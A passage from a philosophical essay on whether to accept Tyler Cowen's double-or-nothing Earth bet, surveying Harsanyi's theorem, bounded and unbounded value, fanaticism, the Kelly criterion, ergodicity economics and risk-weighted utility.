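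Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether there was ever a separate quantity that his scores could fail to measure. She compares "well-being" with the size of cubic packages. We can tell which of two packages is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. She tentatively concludes that talk of well-being before decision theory likewise left it partly open what "twice as well off" meant, so Harsanyi was entitled to settle the matter using gambles. If so, his theorem does support a form of utilitarianism, but risk neutrality about one's own well-being becomes true by definition. To say that one life is twice as good as another, measured from some zero, would just mean that an even chance of it is as good as the other for certain. If we then used the theorem to decide which gambles to accept,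 we would be relying on payoffs that we had measured by judging which gambles are worth accepting.

*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) proves that when Harsanyi's theorem and a similar theorem about an independent measure of utility both hold, the two kinds of utility must coincide. The paper takes this as a sign that at least one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks. If the two kinds of utility should differ, that axiom may be wrong.

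### People who reject expected utility

Harsanyi also assumes that expected utility theory is right for individuals. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, shows what can happen if it isn't. In his example, two people follow risk-weighted expected utility, Lara Buchak's rule that lets people give extra weight to worse outcomes. They can have 5 units of welfare each for certain, or flip a coin that gives 11 to one and 0 to the other. An even chance of 11 is worth only 2.75 to each of them, so both prefer the sure 5. But the flip is certain to raise their total welfare from 10 to 11, so a planner who respects their shared preference must give up the higher total.

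McCarthy and colleagues avoid the assumption altogether. They start with any ranking of prospects for an individual, whether or not it obeys expected utility theory, and show that it fixes a unique social ranking if we accept three principles. The proof is easy to follow in a society where Ann has 11 for certain and Bob has 0:

- We can let a fair coin decide which of them gets the 11. One principle makes this change neutral, because it should not matter who occupies which position.
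- We can then have the coin give both of them 11 or both of them 0. Each person's chances are the same as before, and a principle called Anteriority says that the social ranking depends only on the chances each person faces.
- Ann and Bob now share the same fate, so society should rank this gamble as it would rank the same gamble for one person.

Giving Ann 11 and Bob 0 is therefore as good for society as an even chance of 11 is for an individual. This is better than giving them 5 each if individuals should maximise expected utility, but worse if individuals should weigh gambles as Mogensen's pair do. Diamond would reject the first of these changes and Fleurbaey the second. Accepting both implies that society should be exactly as cautious as its members should be, but it does not yet show that anyone should be risk-neutral.

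### The Earth-doubling bet

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population, but Cowen's bet would either create a population or destroy one. The theorem could apply directly only to people who exist whatever happens, which includes everyone alive today. The bet gives them a 49% chance of an early death and, if they win, a second Earth elsewhere that does not benefit them. If we consider only their own welfare, the bet is worse for every one of them, so the Pareto principle implies that we should decline it. Better odds would not change this unless winning were certain. A person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose, also implies that we should decline.

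Present people may also care about more than their own welfare. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) notes that versions of Harsanyi's theorem sum people's whole utilities, including their concern for others. The sum would then include an altruist's desire for a second Earth, which favours the bet, and a parent's dread of the end of humanity, which counts against it. If everyone alive would refuse the bet, a planner who took it anyway would violate Harsanyi's own premise.

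The case for playing therefore depends on people who will exist only if the bet succeeds. To include them, McCarthy and colleagues count nonexistence as one of the conditions a person can be in. They also need to assume that mixing the same chance of nonexistence into two prospects does not change which is better (they call this Omega Independence). Their argument then works for varying populations and ranks gambles by the average prospect of everyone who might exist.

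This makes Cowen's game easy to analyze. For simplicity, suppose everyone would have an equally good life, and treat extinction as if nobody had existed. Two Earths' worth of people might exist. If we decline, half of them will exist for certain and the rest never will, so the average prospect is a 50% chance of a good life. If we play, each person has a 51% chance. If a good life ranks above nonexistence, and a higher chance of the better outcome is better, we should play. The argument does not assume expected utility theory, so Mogensen's risk-averse pair would be committed to playing too.

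The argument depends mostly on Anteriority. A world certain to contain 1.02 Earths' worth of people, picked at random from the same two Earths' worth, also gives each possible person a 51% chance of existing. Anteriority therefore implies that this world is exactly as good as Cowen's bet, although it carries no risk of extinction. A risk-neutral person will agree, because both have the same expected total. Someone who is risk-averse about world outcomes will think the safe world is obviously better, and will see Anteriority as assuming the point in dispute.

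The verdict also depends on how nonexistence compares with a good life. McCarthy and colleagues give several possibilities, which have very different implications for the bet:

| Assumption about nonexistence | Resulting view | Verdict on Cowen's bet |
|---|---|---|
| A good life is better | Total utilitarianism, or a "critical-level" version that counts only welfare above a set level | Play |
| What matters is how good a life would be if the person existed | A form of average utilitarianism | Playing and declining are equally good |
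| Prospects with different chances of existing can't be ranked | Compare expected totals only when the expected populations are equal | No verdict |

The averaging view implies indifference even with a 1% chance of winning, which is hard to believe. Mogensen objects to giving possible people prospects at all. He thinks a person who never exists has no level of welfare, not even zero, so we can't average her welfare over outcomes in which she doesn't exist. Others give nonexistence a welfare of zero. McCarthy and colleagues don't commit to the claim that existence can be better or worse for a person than nonexistence. They allow the comparison to express a judgement about which outcome is better overall.

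Gustafsson and colleagues derive a similar conclusion without comparing anyone's life with nonexistence from that person's own point of view. Their central principle applies only to people who are certain to exist. In their example, two states are equally likely. Ann has a welfare of 1 in one state and doesn't exist in the other, and the choice makes no difference to her:

| Option | State 1 (Ann, Bob) | State 2 (Ann, Bob) |
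|---|---|---|
| Option F | 1, 1 | absent, 7 |
| Option G | 1, 9 | absent, 1 |

Bob has an even chance of 1 or 7 under option F, and of 1 or 9 under option G. Option G is better for him and affects nobody else. The possible totals are 2 and 7 under option F, and 10 and 1 under option G. A planner who looks only at the lowest possible total will therefore choose option F, as will one who maximises the expected logarithm of the total, even though this gives Bob worse prospects and benefits no one.

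If we rule out such choices and accept some further assumptions, Gustafsson and colleagues prove that social value must be an expected sum over individuals, in which each life contributes according to its welfare relative to a critical level. The sum can give extra weight to improving bad lives, but it does not allow risk aversion about the total itself. The main assumptions are that we can rank any two populations, whatever their sizes, and that one option is better than another if it turns out at least as well in every state and better in some. None of these principles conflicts on its own with Fleurbaey's preference for a shared fate, but together they imply that a shared fate is exactly as good as letting the coin pick a winner.

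The example of Bob is the best evidence that equal concern for individuals leads to risk neutrality, at least about this sum. To resist it, a planner has to say that a nearly empty world is bad in a way that isn't bad for anyone. That view is coherent, and many people who dread extinction seem to hold it. They can care equally about everyone's welfare and also want humanity to continue. Impartial benevolence alone rules out their caution only if individual welfare is all that matters. Even then, it supports Cowen's bet only if the lives we might create count as much as the lives we would be risking, and if a second Earth would double the total.

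## Can the value of the future double?

The case for playing Cowen's game assumes that two Earths are worth about twice as much as one. Whether they are depends on what "twice as good" means. Philosophers define it in two ways, which lead to different arguments about the bet.

*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought, uses gambles to define how good a future is. One future is twice as good as another if a 50-50 gamble between it and extinction is exactly as good as getting the other for sure. The paper sets the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve at 1. A future exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best one and a 70% chance of extinction has a value of 0.3.

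Anyone who measures value with gambles in this way has to agree that the coin flip Ellison described in court is better than no flip, because "more than twice as good" just means good enough to justify the flip. They can still disagree about whether a second Earth, or anything else we could achieve, is that good. Even if it is, Forethought points out that we may hope for a gamble without being entitled to take it, since it may be very wrong to run large risks on other people's behalf.

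The other definition measures value independently, for instance by adding up the welfare in every life. Two equally happy Earths then have twice the value of one, but this doesn't settle whether we should risk one Earth for a chance of two. Greaves's doubts about whether well-being has a natural unit matter less here, because we can at least count lives that are equally good.

Someone who turns down the bet may think a second Earth adds less value than the first, or she may think it adds just as much but dislike risk in the total value. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that expected utility theory can represent both attitudes with the same curve, which turns outcomes into scores and flattens as the outcomes get better. If we define value by her choices between gambles, only the first explanation is available.

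### Common-sense utopia

Forethought's essay and a later paper on its website, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), both use a case called common-sense utopia to test whether the curve flattens, and how soon. In this scenario, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little.

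Suppose we could swap common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of an even better future and a 99.9% chance of painless near-term extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports that, intuitively, no future is good enough to make the swap worthwhile. If so, the best possible future is at most 1,000 times as good as common-sense utopia, so the value of common-sense utopia could double fewer than ten times. Anyone who would also refuse the swap at even odds, however good the better future might be, must think that common-sense utopia already has more than half of all possible value and so could not double in value even once.

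Others think value grows in proportion to resources, so that twice as many well-used star systems are twice as good. Forethought estimates that humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies containing 10^22 stars. On the linear view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. The value of a utopia around a single star could double about 73 times before humanity was using all 10^22 stars equally well. But the linear view also favours giving up common-sense utopia for a 0.001% chance of a near-best future.

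Futures can also fall short in quality. Forethought illustrates this with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent scores, which might represent things like happiness, freedom and diversity. Each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five scores, the average score is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03, because one low score makes the whole product low. A future better than three-quarters of the others has a value of 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them has a value of about 0.48, so the first could double three times and still be worse than the second.

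The model's numbers are assumptions, but they show how a future that looks good could still be far from the best. They do little to support taking Cowen's bet, since a duplicate Earth would have the original's flaws. Fixing those flaws could double the value of the future without a 49% chance of extinction.

### The bet under a ceiling

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes bounded total utilitarianism, a theory that adds up everyone's well-being and converts the total into a value that can never exceed some maximum. A simple example is the function 1 − e^(−x), where x is total well-being and extinction counts as zero. Its curve is almost straight when x is small and flattens as it approaches 1.

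If winning doubles x, the 51% bet is worth taking when

0.51 × (1 − e^(−2x)) > 1 − e^(−x).

The expression in brackets on the left equals (1 − e^(−x)) × (1 + e^(−x)). Dividing both sides by 1 − e^(−x) gives

0.51 × (1 + e^(−x)) > 1.

So e^(−x) must be above about 0.961, which means that 1 − e^(−x), the value of the world now, must be below about 0.039. The bet is worth taking only if the world has less than about 3.9% of the maximum value. For any chance of winning p above one half, the cut-off is 2 − 1/p:

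| Chance of winning | Play only if the world has less than this share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 51% | 3.9% |
| 60% | 33.3% |
| 75% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 88.9% |
| 99% | 99.0% |

For illustration, Forethought gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.8 on bounded views. With this curve, doubling its welfare would raise its value only to 0.96, so we should bet it on a doubling only if the chance of winning were above 83%.

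Cowen's bet stakes everything that Earth might become, as well as the present world, which might seem to fall well below 3.9% given its poverty, wars and factory farms. Suppose Earth has a 10% chance of reaching common-sense utopia and a 90% chance of having no value. Declining the bet is then worth 0.08. Playing is worth about 0.05 if both Earths must share the same fate, and about 0.078 if their fates are independent. Someone who accepts this curve should therefore decline even if she is fairly pessimistic about Earth's prospects.

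### Lives beyond our reach

If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, how close we are to it depends on lives we can't affect. Beckstead and Thomas find this hard to believe. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty could hardly become trivial just because wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, adapts an old objection from population ethics that we shouldn't need to study ancient Egypt to find out what to do now. With a ceiling, the choice between a safe option and a risky one can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

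Unaffected lives can also make a bounded view behave like a linear one. Another curve with a ceiling of 1 is x/(1 + x), where x is the universe's total welfare and Earth's future counts as one unit. If nothing else exists, Earth's future brings the universe halfway to the ceiling, and we need at least a 75% chance of winning to stake it on double or nothing. If 48 Earths' worth of welfare already exists beyond our reach, we need only a 51% chance.

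This is the smallness argument again, with humanity in place of the small donor. Forethought and *Beyond Existential Risk* both use it to argue that a ceiling on the value of the universe would make little practical difference, because the universe is probably so large that it contains many alien civilisations.

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove related results for theories that don't simply add up the value of each life. In one of their examples, ten billion people have a welfare of 1 each, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. If no one else exists, average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average welfare, favours raising the ten billion, however many new people we could create. But suppose another trillion people live elsewhere with a welfare of 1. Creating 100 billion new people then raises the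 average to about 1.045, while helping the ten billion raises it to only about 1.01. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population, which includes past animals and perhaps distant aliens, is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present human population.

But whether a large background has this effect on a bounded view depends on the shape of the curve. With 1 − e^(−x), a known amount of welfare elsewhere shrinks all the differences in value between our options by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. If Earth alone would bring an empty universe halfway to the ceiling, a double-or-nothing bet on Earth requires a two-in-three chance of winning, whether the universe is empty or full. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the tanh curve as an example, and it behaves in nearly the same way once the background is large. A defender of bounded value can therefore choose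 a curve that keeps her cautious in a big universe, but she must then accept that saving the Earth has almost no value if the universe is full enough.

She also still faces a case from Beckstead and Thomas in which another galaxy may or may not be full of good lives. One project would create people only if that galaxy is full, and a second only in some unlikely situation where it is empty. A bounded view can favour the second project even if the first would create a trillion times as many people with a trillion times the probability, because extra people add so little value when the other galaxy is full.

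One way to leave aliens and ancient Egyptians out of the calculation is to put the ceiling on the difference humanity makes, instead of on the value of the universe. Forethought replies that such a view can favour one option over another that stochastically dominates it.

### Badness without a floor

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that value has no floor, even if it has a ceiling. Suppose people will use all the resources of the solar system to keep a huge number of beings alive in excruciating pain. We could build a machine that might end civilisation painlessly before this begins, but if it fails, there will be ten times as many victims. If the first hell were close to a floor, the larger one would be hardly any worse, so even a small chance of success would justify using the machine. That seems badly wrong. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the machine needs a better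 than 90% chance of success.

If value has a ceiling but no floor, humanity's survival can look bad in expectation. Suppose common-sense utopia around one star is close to the ceiling. Spreading happiness to the other 10^22 stars would then add almost nothing, but filling them with torment could be more than 10^22 times as bad as utopia is good. Even a 1-in-10^22 chance of that outcome would outweigh the good we could expect from surviving, and *Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that promoting extinction might then be one of the best things to do. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion from risk aversion. Someone who accepted this would still turn down Cowen's bet, because winning would double the expected torment, but she would prefer certain extinction to either taking or declining the bet.

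Most people will see this as a reason to doubt the ceiling. Its defenders could add a floor, but they would then have to accept the machine even when it will probably fail. They would also have to decide how to combine good and bad things within a single future, and Forethought finds problems with both obvious methods:

- **Subtract the bad from the good, then apply the curve.** Millions of galaxies of suffering could be exactly balanced by millions of happy ones, making the whole no better than extinction. One common-sense utopia around one more star would then turn it into a near-best future.
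- **Apply the curve to the good and the bad separately.** If a single star system's worth of happiness is more than halfway to the ceiling, a single star system's worth of suffering can be more than halfway to the floor. A civilisation spread over 10^22 stars would lose more than half its potential value if one part in 10^22 of it were bad.

Forethought finds the second method more natural. It concludes that on most plausible views, with or without a ceiling, only a narrow range of futures achieve most of the possible value. If that is right, the future probably has room to double in value. On the second method, however, the doubling would come from getting rid of suffering, and a duplicate Earth would add more suffering.

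### Tiny chances of vast value

Despite these objections, giving up the ceiling may be worse than keeping it. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each one looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the person dies that night, holding a ticket that promised 10^50,000 years but had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

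Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices has at least one of three unwelcome features. On a timid theory, it is sometimes permissible to pass up a gain, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in the probability of a smaller one. On a reckless theory, we should give up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something good enough. On a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Someone who maximises expected value is timid if there is an upper limit on the value they assign to outcomes, and reckless if there isn't.

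Wilkinson calls this kind of recklessness fanaticism and illustrates it with a choice about how to spend $2,000. The money could buy bed nets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or it could fund research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. If value has no ceiling, the research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100 and the bed nets could save a billion people.

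Recklessness also conflicts with some very plausible principles. Beckstead and Thomas construct a gamble, modelled on the St Petersburg game, that a reckless person must rank above every one of its possible prizes. They also imagine descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. If these descendants are reckless, they will probably spend nearly all their resources looking for it instead of building a utopia, and may never stop.

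Wilkinson accepts fanaticism anyway, partly because he thinks the alternatives are worse and partly because he distrusts our intuitions about small probabilities. He cites evidence that jurors are as likely to convict when a fingerprint match has a 1-in-100 chance of being a false positive as when the chance is 1 in 1 million. *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2023) defends the argument from ancient Egypt against more recent critics.

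Timidity has strange consequences even at ordinary probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas start with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose we can change the rescue so that, if it succeeds, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and otherwise saves 999. That looks like a clear improvement. We can repeat the change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller one by one. After 1,000 changes, we have a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise save no one. Someone who thinks the value of saving 1,000 lives is already within 1% of the ceiling can't prefer this to the original rescue, so she has to reject at least one of the changes.

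A ceiling on value doesn't stop long shots from being the better choice either. If history has almost certainly gone so well that the world is near the maximum, further improvements hardly matter. Beckstead and Thomas point out that it may then be better to help a few people in the unlikely case that the historical record is wrong than to help everyone in the likely case that it is right.

The problem remains even if we are unsure whether there is a ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas apply Harsanyi's theorem to moral theories instead of people. If we maximise expected utility and always follow the theories when they agree, our overall utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. One theory without a ceiling makes the sum unbounded, however little weight it gets, so we become reckless even if we only slightly believe in recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas accept that this could be a reason to reject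 that way of handling moral uncertainty.

At less extreme odds, the weights can determine which plan is better. Forethought compares a cautious plan with a bolder one. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The bold plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If a near-best future is worth 1 and dystopia is worth −1, the cautious plan scores 0.77 and the bold one 0.6 on a bounded view where common-sense utopia is worth 0.8. They score about 0.05 and 0.6 on a linear view where it is worth 0.0001. Forethought finds that different ways of putting such theories on a common scale favour different plans, and there is no agreement on which to use.

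Cowen's bet doesn't involve tiny probabilities, so we can reject fanaticism and still accept it. Suppose we accept the curve 1 − e^(−x) and think Earth's future is worth just under 3.9% of the maximum, so that the best possible future is a little over 25 times as good. We would refuse to stake Earth on a 3% chance of any prize, however good, but we would accept Cowen's 51% chance of a second Earth. A ceiling on value justifies declining his bet only if it is fairly low compared with the value of the future Earth can already expect. Rejecting fanaticism gives us no reason to think the ceiling is that low. The best evidence for a low ceiling is the appeal of common-sense utopia and people's unwillingness to risk it for something better.

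## Does repeating a favourable bet make ruin certain, and is that a reason to refuse it?

Cowen also asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing. Suppose value can keep doubling and each round stakes every Earth won so far. After n rounds there is a 0.51^n chance of having 2^n Earths, and otherwise there are none. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2%.

| Rounds | Chance that anything survives | Earths if it does | Expected Earths |
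|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 26% | 4 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% (1 in 840) | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | about 1 in 700,000 | about 1 million | 1.49 |
| 100 | about 6 in 10^30 | about 10^30 | 7.24 |

A plan to stop after ten rounds has an expected value of 1.22 Earths, and adding an eleventh round raises that by 2%. An extra round adds 2% to any plan that has a last round, so a risk-neutral player can improve on every such plan. But if she decides one round at a time and always takes the option with the higher expected value, she never stops. She then loses everything with probability 1, so she ends up following the plan she ranks last, which has an expected value of zero.

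Constantin explains this by saying that expected value counts winning streaks with zero probability. A reader pointed out that this can't be right, because outcomes with zero probability add nothing to an expected value. The expected value of each finite plan comes from a winning streak that is very unlikely but possible.

Bankman-Fried confined his doubts to infinite cases, and when the number of rounds is fixed, a risk-neutral player does have a best plan, which is to play every round. Forethought's star count allows about 73 doublings for a utopia that starts around one star. Playing them all would multiply the utopia's expected value by 4.2 and leave it about a 1 in 2 × 10^21 chance of surviving.

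### The St Petersburg game

Nicolaus Bernoulli described the original puzzle in 1713. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (Peters, 2011) gives a version in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. She wins $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of game adds 50 cents to the expected payout, so the expected payout is infinite, but people rarely offer more than $10 to play. If the casino can't pay out more than $1 billion, the expected payout is only about $15.

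As in the St Petersburg game, the prize in Cowen's game doubles each time its probability roughly halves, so very rare outcomes matter as much to the expected value as common ones. But the St Petersburg player always leaves with at least $1, and a single ticket has infinite expected value. Cowen's player has to choose when to stop, and any plan to stop after a finite number of bets has a finite expected value.

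Playing ten rounds would be a terrible idea, but that doesn't show that the first round is a mistake. It is a problem for anyone who would accept a round however many Earths were at stake, because if she maximises expected utility, she will want to play all ten. She will want to play the tenth round whatever she has by then. Knowing this, she will want to play the ninth, and so on back to the first. Someone who objects to the whole series therefore has to refuse at least one round, but not necessarily the first. If value has a ceiling, for instance, the first few doublings might be worth the risk.

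The economist Paul Samuelson made the reverse argument in *Risk and Uncertainty*. Someone who would refuse a bet at every level of wealth shouldn't accept a long series of such bets either. A hundred bets of $100 may make an overall loss less likely, but they also make it possible to lose $10,000.

### The Kelly criterion

Repeating a favourable bet doesn't always make ruin certain. It does in Cowen's game because the player stakes everything every round at the same odds. If the chance of losing halved each round, from 49% to 24.5% and so on, a player who never stopped would have about a 30% chance of surviving forever. Keeping something in reserve also helps. Someone who started with 50 Earths and staked one per round at Cowen's odds would have about a 14% chance of ever losing them all, even if they never stopped playing.

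In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler should stake if she can choose the amount. Suppose she bets a fraction f of her money each round at even odds, and wins with probability p. Winning multiplies her money by 1 + f, and losing multiplies it by 1 − f. In the long run she wins about a fraction p of the rounds, so the logarithm of her money grows each round by about

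g(f) = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

This is largest when its slope is zero:

p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), so f = 2p − 1.

With a 51% chance of winning, she should stake 2% of whatever she has. With a 60% chance, she should stake 20%.

Kelly's rule maximises the long-run growth rate of her money, and as she keeps playing, her chance of being ahead of someone using a substantially different rule approaches 100%. It does not maximise her average wealth. If she instead stakes 10% of her money each round with a 51% chance of winning, then after 1,000 rounds she will have 7.4 times her original money on average, but she will typically have lost 95% of it. About half of that average comes from the luckiest one in a thousand runs.

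A gambler who follows the Kelly rule can still lose almost all her money. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) reports 1,000 simulations of a gambler who starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14%. With Kelly betting, she finished with more than $100,000 in 166 of the simulations, but with $18 in the worst one. When she staked half as much, she finished with more than $100,000 only once, and her worst result was $145.

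Kelly's reasoning doesn't apply directly to Cowen's game, where the player must stake everything or nothing. A player who maximises expected log wealth would refuse at any odds short of certainty. But the argument for maximising log wealth relies on a long series of partial bets, which a single all-or-nothing offer doesn't provide. If Cowen let the player stake Earths one at a time, she would follow Kelly's rule by waiting until she had 50 before risking one.

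### Samuelson's objection

Samuelson argues that even gamblers who can choose their stakes have no general reason to follow Kelly's rule. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), he concedes that someone who maximises expected log wealth will almost certainly beat him in the long run. But he bets according to his own tastes for risk, and he need not want to come out ahead as often as possible. In *The backward art of investing money*, he writes that only people with logarithmic utility should try to maximise long-run growth.

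Suppose one gambler stakes all her money on each of ten double-or-nothing bets with a 51% chance of winning, while a second stakes only 2% of hers each time. The second has a 99.88% chance of finishing richer than the first. But on average the first finishes with 1.22 times her original money, and the second with only 1.004 times. If the first gambler cares only about the average, her high chance of losing gives her no reason to change her mind.

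The same objection supports people who stake less than the Kelly criterion recommends. Ziemba understood from Samuelson's letters that Samuelson thought real investors behave more like someone who stakes half the Kelly amount. Ziemba grants that Samuelson's objections are theoretically correct, but thinks Kelly betting is extremely valuable in many applications.

In a 2020 Twitter thread that Constantin quotes, Bankman-Fried reasoned much as Samuelson did. He imagined having $100,000 and one chance to take a bet that pays 10,000 to 1 and wins 10% of the time. Under Kelly's rule he would stake about $10,000, but he said he would stake about $50,000 because his utility was "closer to linear". Constantin replies that the logarithm in Kelly's rule comes from the way repeated bets multiply, not from an assumption about utility, and that staking more than Kelly means relying on unlikely winning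 streaks.

Constantin is right about where the logarithm comes from, but the derivation doesn't show that everyone should want the fastest growth. The advice to ignore unlikely streaks is also unclear in Cowen's game. Someone who ignores any outcome with less than a 1% chance would reject a ten-round plan, but could accept each of the ten rounds as it came, because the chance of winning any single round is well above 1%. She needs another reason to judge the rounds together.

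In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2025) study standard utility functions with a constant degree of risk aversion. They show that, over a long period, the typical run of luck determines an investor's best choice only if her utility is logarithmic. An investor who is less risk-averse than that should choose as if she will be unusually lucky, and one who is more risk-averse should choose as if she will be unusually unlucky. They take no position on whether people should let unlikely events guide them in this way.

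### Averages over time

The physicist Ole Peters, the leading figure in a school called ergodicity economics, thinks the mistake is averaging over possible outcomes at all. He argues that an expected value is an average over parallel universes that the gambler will never visit. It matters only if many gamblers pool their winnings, or if it matches what one gambler will experience over time. A process is ergodic when the average over possible outcomes equals the average over time. Repeatedly betting a fraction of one's wealth isn't ergodic. A gambler who keeps staking 10% of their wealth on a 51% chance of doubling the stake will probably lose money in the long run, even though their expected wealth rises with every bet.

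Peters therefore ranks gambles by how fast wealth grows over time. When gains and losses multiply, this leads to the same choices as logarithmic utility, but Peters thinks we can then justify them without appealing to anyone's tastes. Measuring outcomes in utility instead of money doesn't necessarily make the two averages equal. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou 2018) describes a gamble in which expected utility rises by 5% a round, while almost every individual's utility eventually falls by about 5% a round.

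Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory involves no parallel universes and no assumption about ergodicity. It ranks probability distributions, and nobody has to receive the average. They also give a case in which growth is a poor guide. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each last three rounds:

- Process A is certain to divide her wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves her with a fraction of a cent.
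- Process B has a 99.99% chance each round of multiplying her wealth by ten, and otherwise divides it by 10^200,000.

Process B gives her a better than 99.9% chance of ending up with $10 million. But process A has the higher average growth rate, because the rare loss in process B is so extreme. Extinction would be more extreme still, so ranking options by growth would mean refusing any added chance of extinction, however small the chance or large the benefit.

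Peters also cites an experiment by Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*. Participants' choices fitted roughly logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied their wealth, and roughly linear utility when gambles added to or subtracted from it. Doctor and colleagues, commenting on an earlier version, object that the analysis treated each of 312 choices as if it were the only one, although the experimenters paid out on just ten, picked at random. Even if the result holds up, it shows only how people gamble with modest sums, not how an altruist should take risks with civilisation.

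Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, complains that the approach has produced few testable predictions, and doubts that it can explain how people should divide their income between spending and saving over a lifetime. The more serious problem with applying it to Cowen's game is that the bet might happen only once. Peters argues that no decision is isolated, because its consequences unfold over time. That is true, but a world that wins Cowen's bet can stop after one round, so the growth rate from endless repetition need not apply to it.

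### Lost gains and irreversible loss

Someone who goes broke misses every later opportunity to gain. This is a good reason to avoid ruin, but expected value already accounts for it if we include those opportunities. Suppose a later generation could play one round of Cowen's game with a 90% chance of winning. Declining now and playing then is worth 1.8 Earths. If value can double only once, playing now is worth 1.02 Earths, so a risk-neutral person should wait. But if the winners of today's bet could stake both Earths on the later one, playing twice is worth 1.02 × 1.8 ≈ 1.84 Earths, and she should accept both bets.

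*Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) shows that a point of no return can make an investor more cautious. The investor in the paper maximises expected log wealth, but must stop for good, with a reduced sum, if her wealth falls to a certain threshold. If her wealth moves without sudden jumps and could reach the threshold in the time available, she should always stake less than Kelly's amount, because stopping would cost her money and end her chance of growth in the remaining time. An observer who didn't know about the threshold would conclude that she was unusually averse to risk.

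A special aversion to irreversible loss goes further, because it counts against a bet even after we have included everything we would lose. One precautionary argument for it is that no generation owns the future. Extinction would leave nobody able to reverse the decision, so the people who risked it would have exceeded their authority even if the odds were good. Another is that most losses leave survivors whom we can compensate, or who may come to think the gamble was worthwhile, but extinction leaves none. Both arguments apply however large the prize is. A risk-neutral critic could reply that turning down a once-only offer is also irreversible, since the people on the second Earth will then never exist.

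It is also hard to decide how strong this aversion should be. A rule against any increase in the risk of ruin, even by one in a trillion, is timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. Eden and colleagues find that when an investor's fear of ruin has no limit, arbitrarily unlikely disasters can dominate her choices and keep her from ever becoming very rich.

Repetition is also a problem if we instead accept only risks below some small threshold. A 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction might seem tolerable, but taking that risk 10,000 times leaves only about a 37% chance of survival. The threshold would have to apply to the total risk from the whole series, so whether we may take a risk today would depend on how many more we expect people to take.

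Inaction can also risk ruin. Caution is easy in Cowen's game because Earth is safe if the player declines. Suppose instead that civilisation faces a 0.1% chance of extinction every year, and that a new technology would cut this to 0.01% but has a 5% chance of killing everyone when we first use it. Over a century, we have about a 90% chance of surviving without the technology and a 94% chance with it. Someone who cares only about avoiding extinction should use it if she is looking more than about 57 years ahead. But if 20 years of research would reduce the initial risk from 5% to 1%, she should wait, because the delay adds only about a 2% chance of extinction.

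## Is it reasonable to give worse outcomes extra weight?

Someone might refuse Cowen's bet even though she thinks a second Earth would double the world's value and has no special aversion to ruin. She may care more about how things turn out if they go badly than if they go well. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is the leading theory of this attitude, which Buchak argues can be rational.

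Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates giving worse outcomes extra weight with the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. The second reserve has the higher expected value, at 50 species, but Pettigrew thinks Sheila can rationally choose the first. Diminishing returns don't explain her choice, because the hundredth species pleases her as much as the first.

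### How the weighting works

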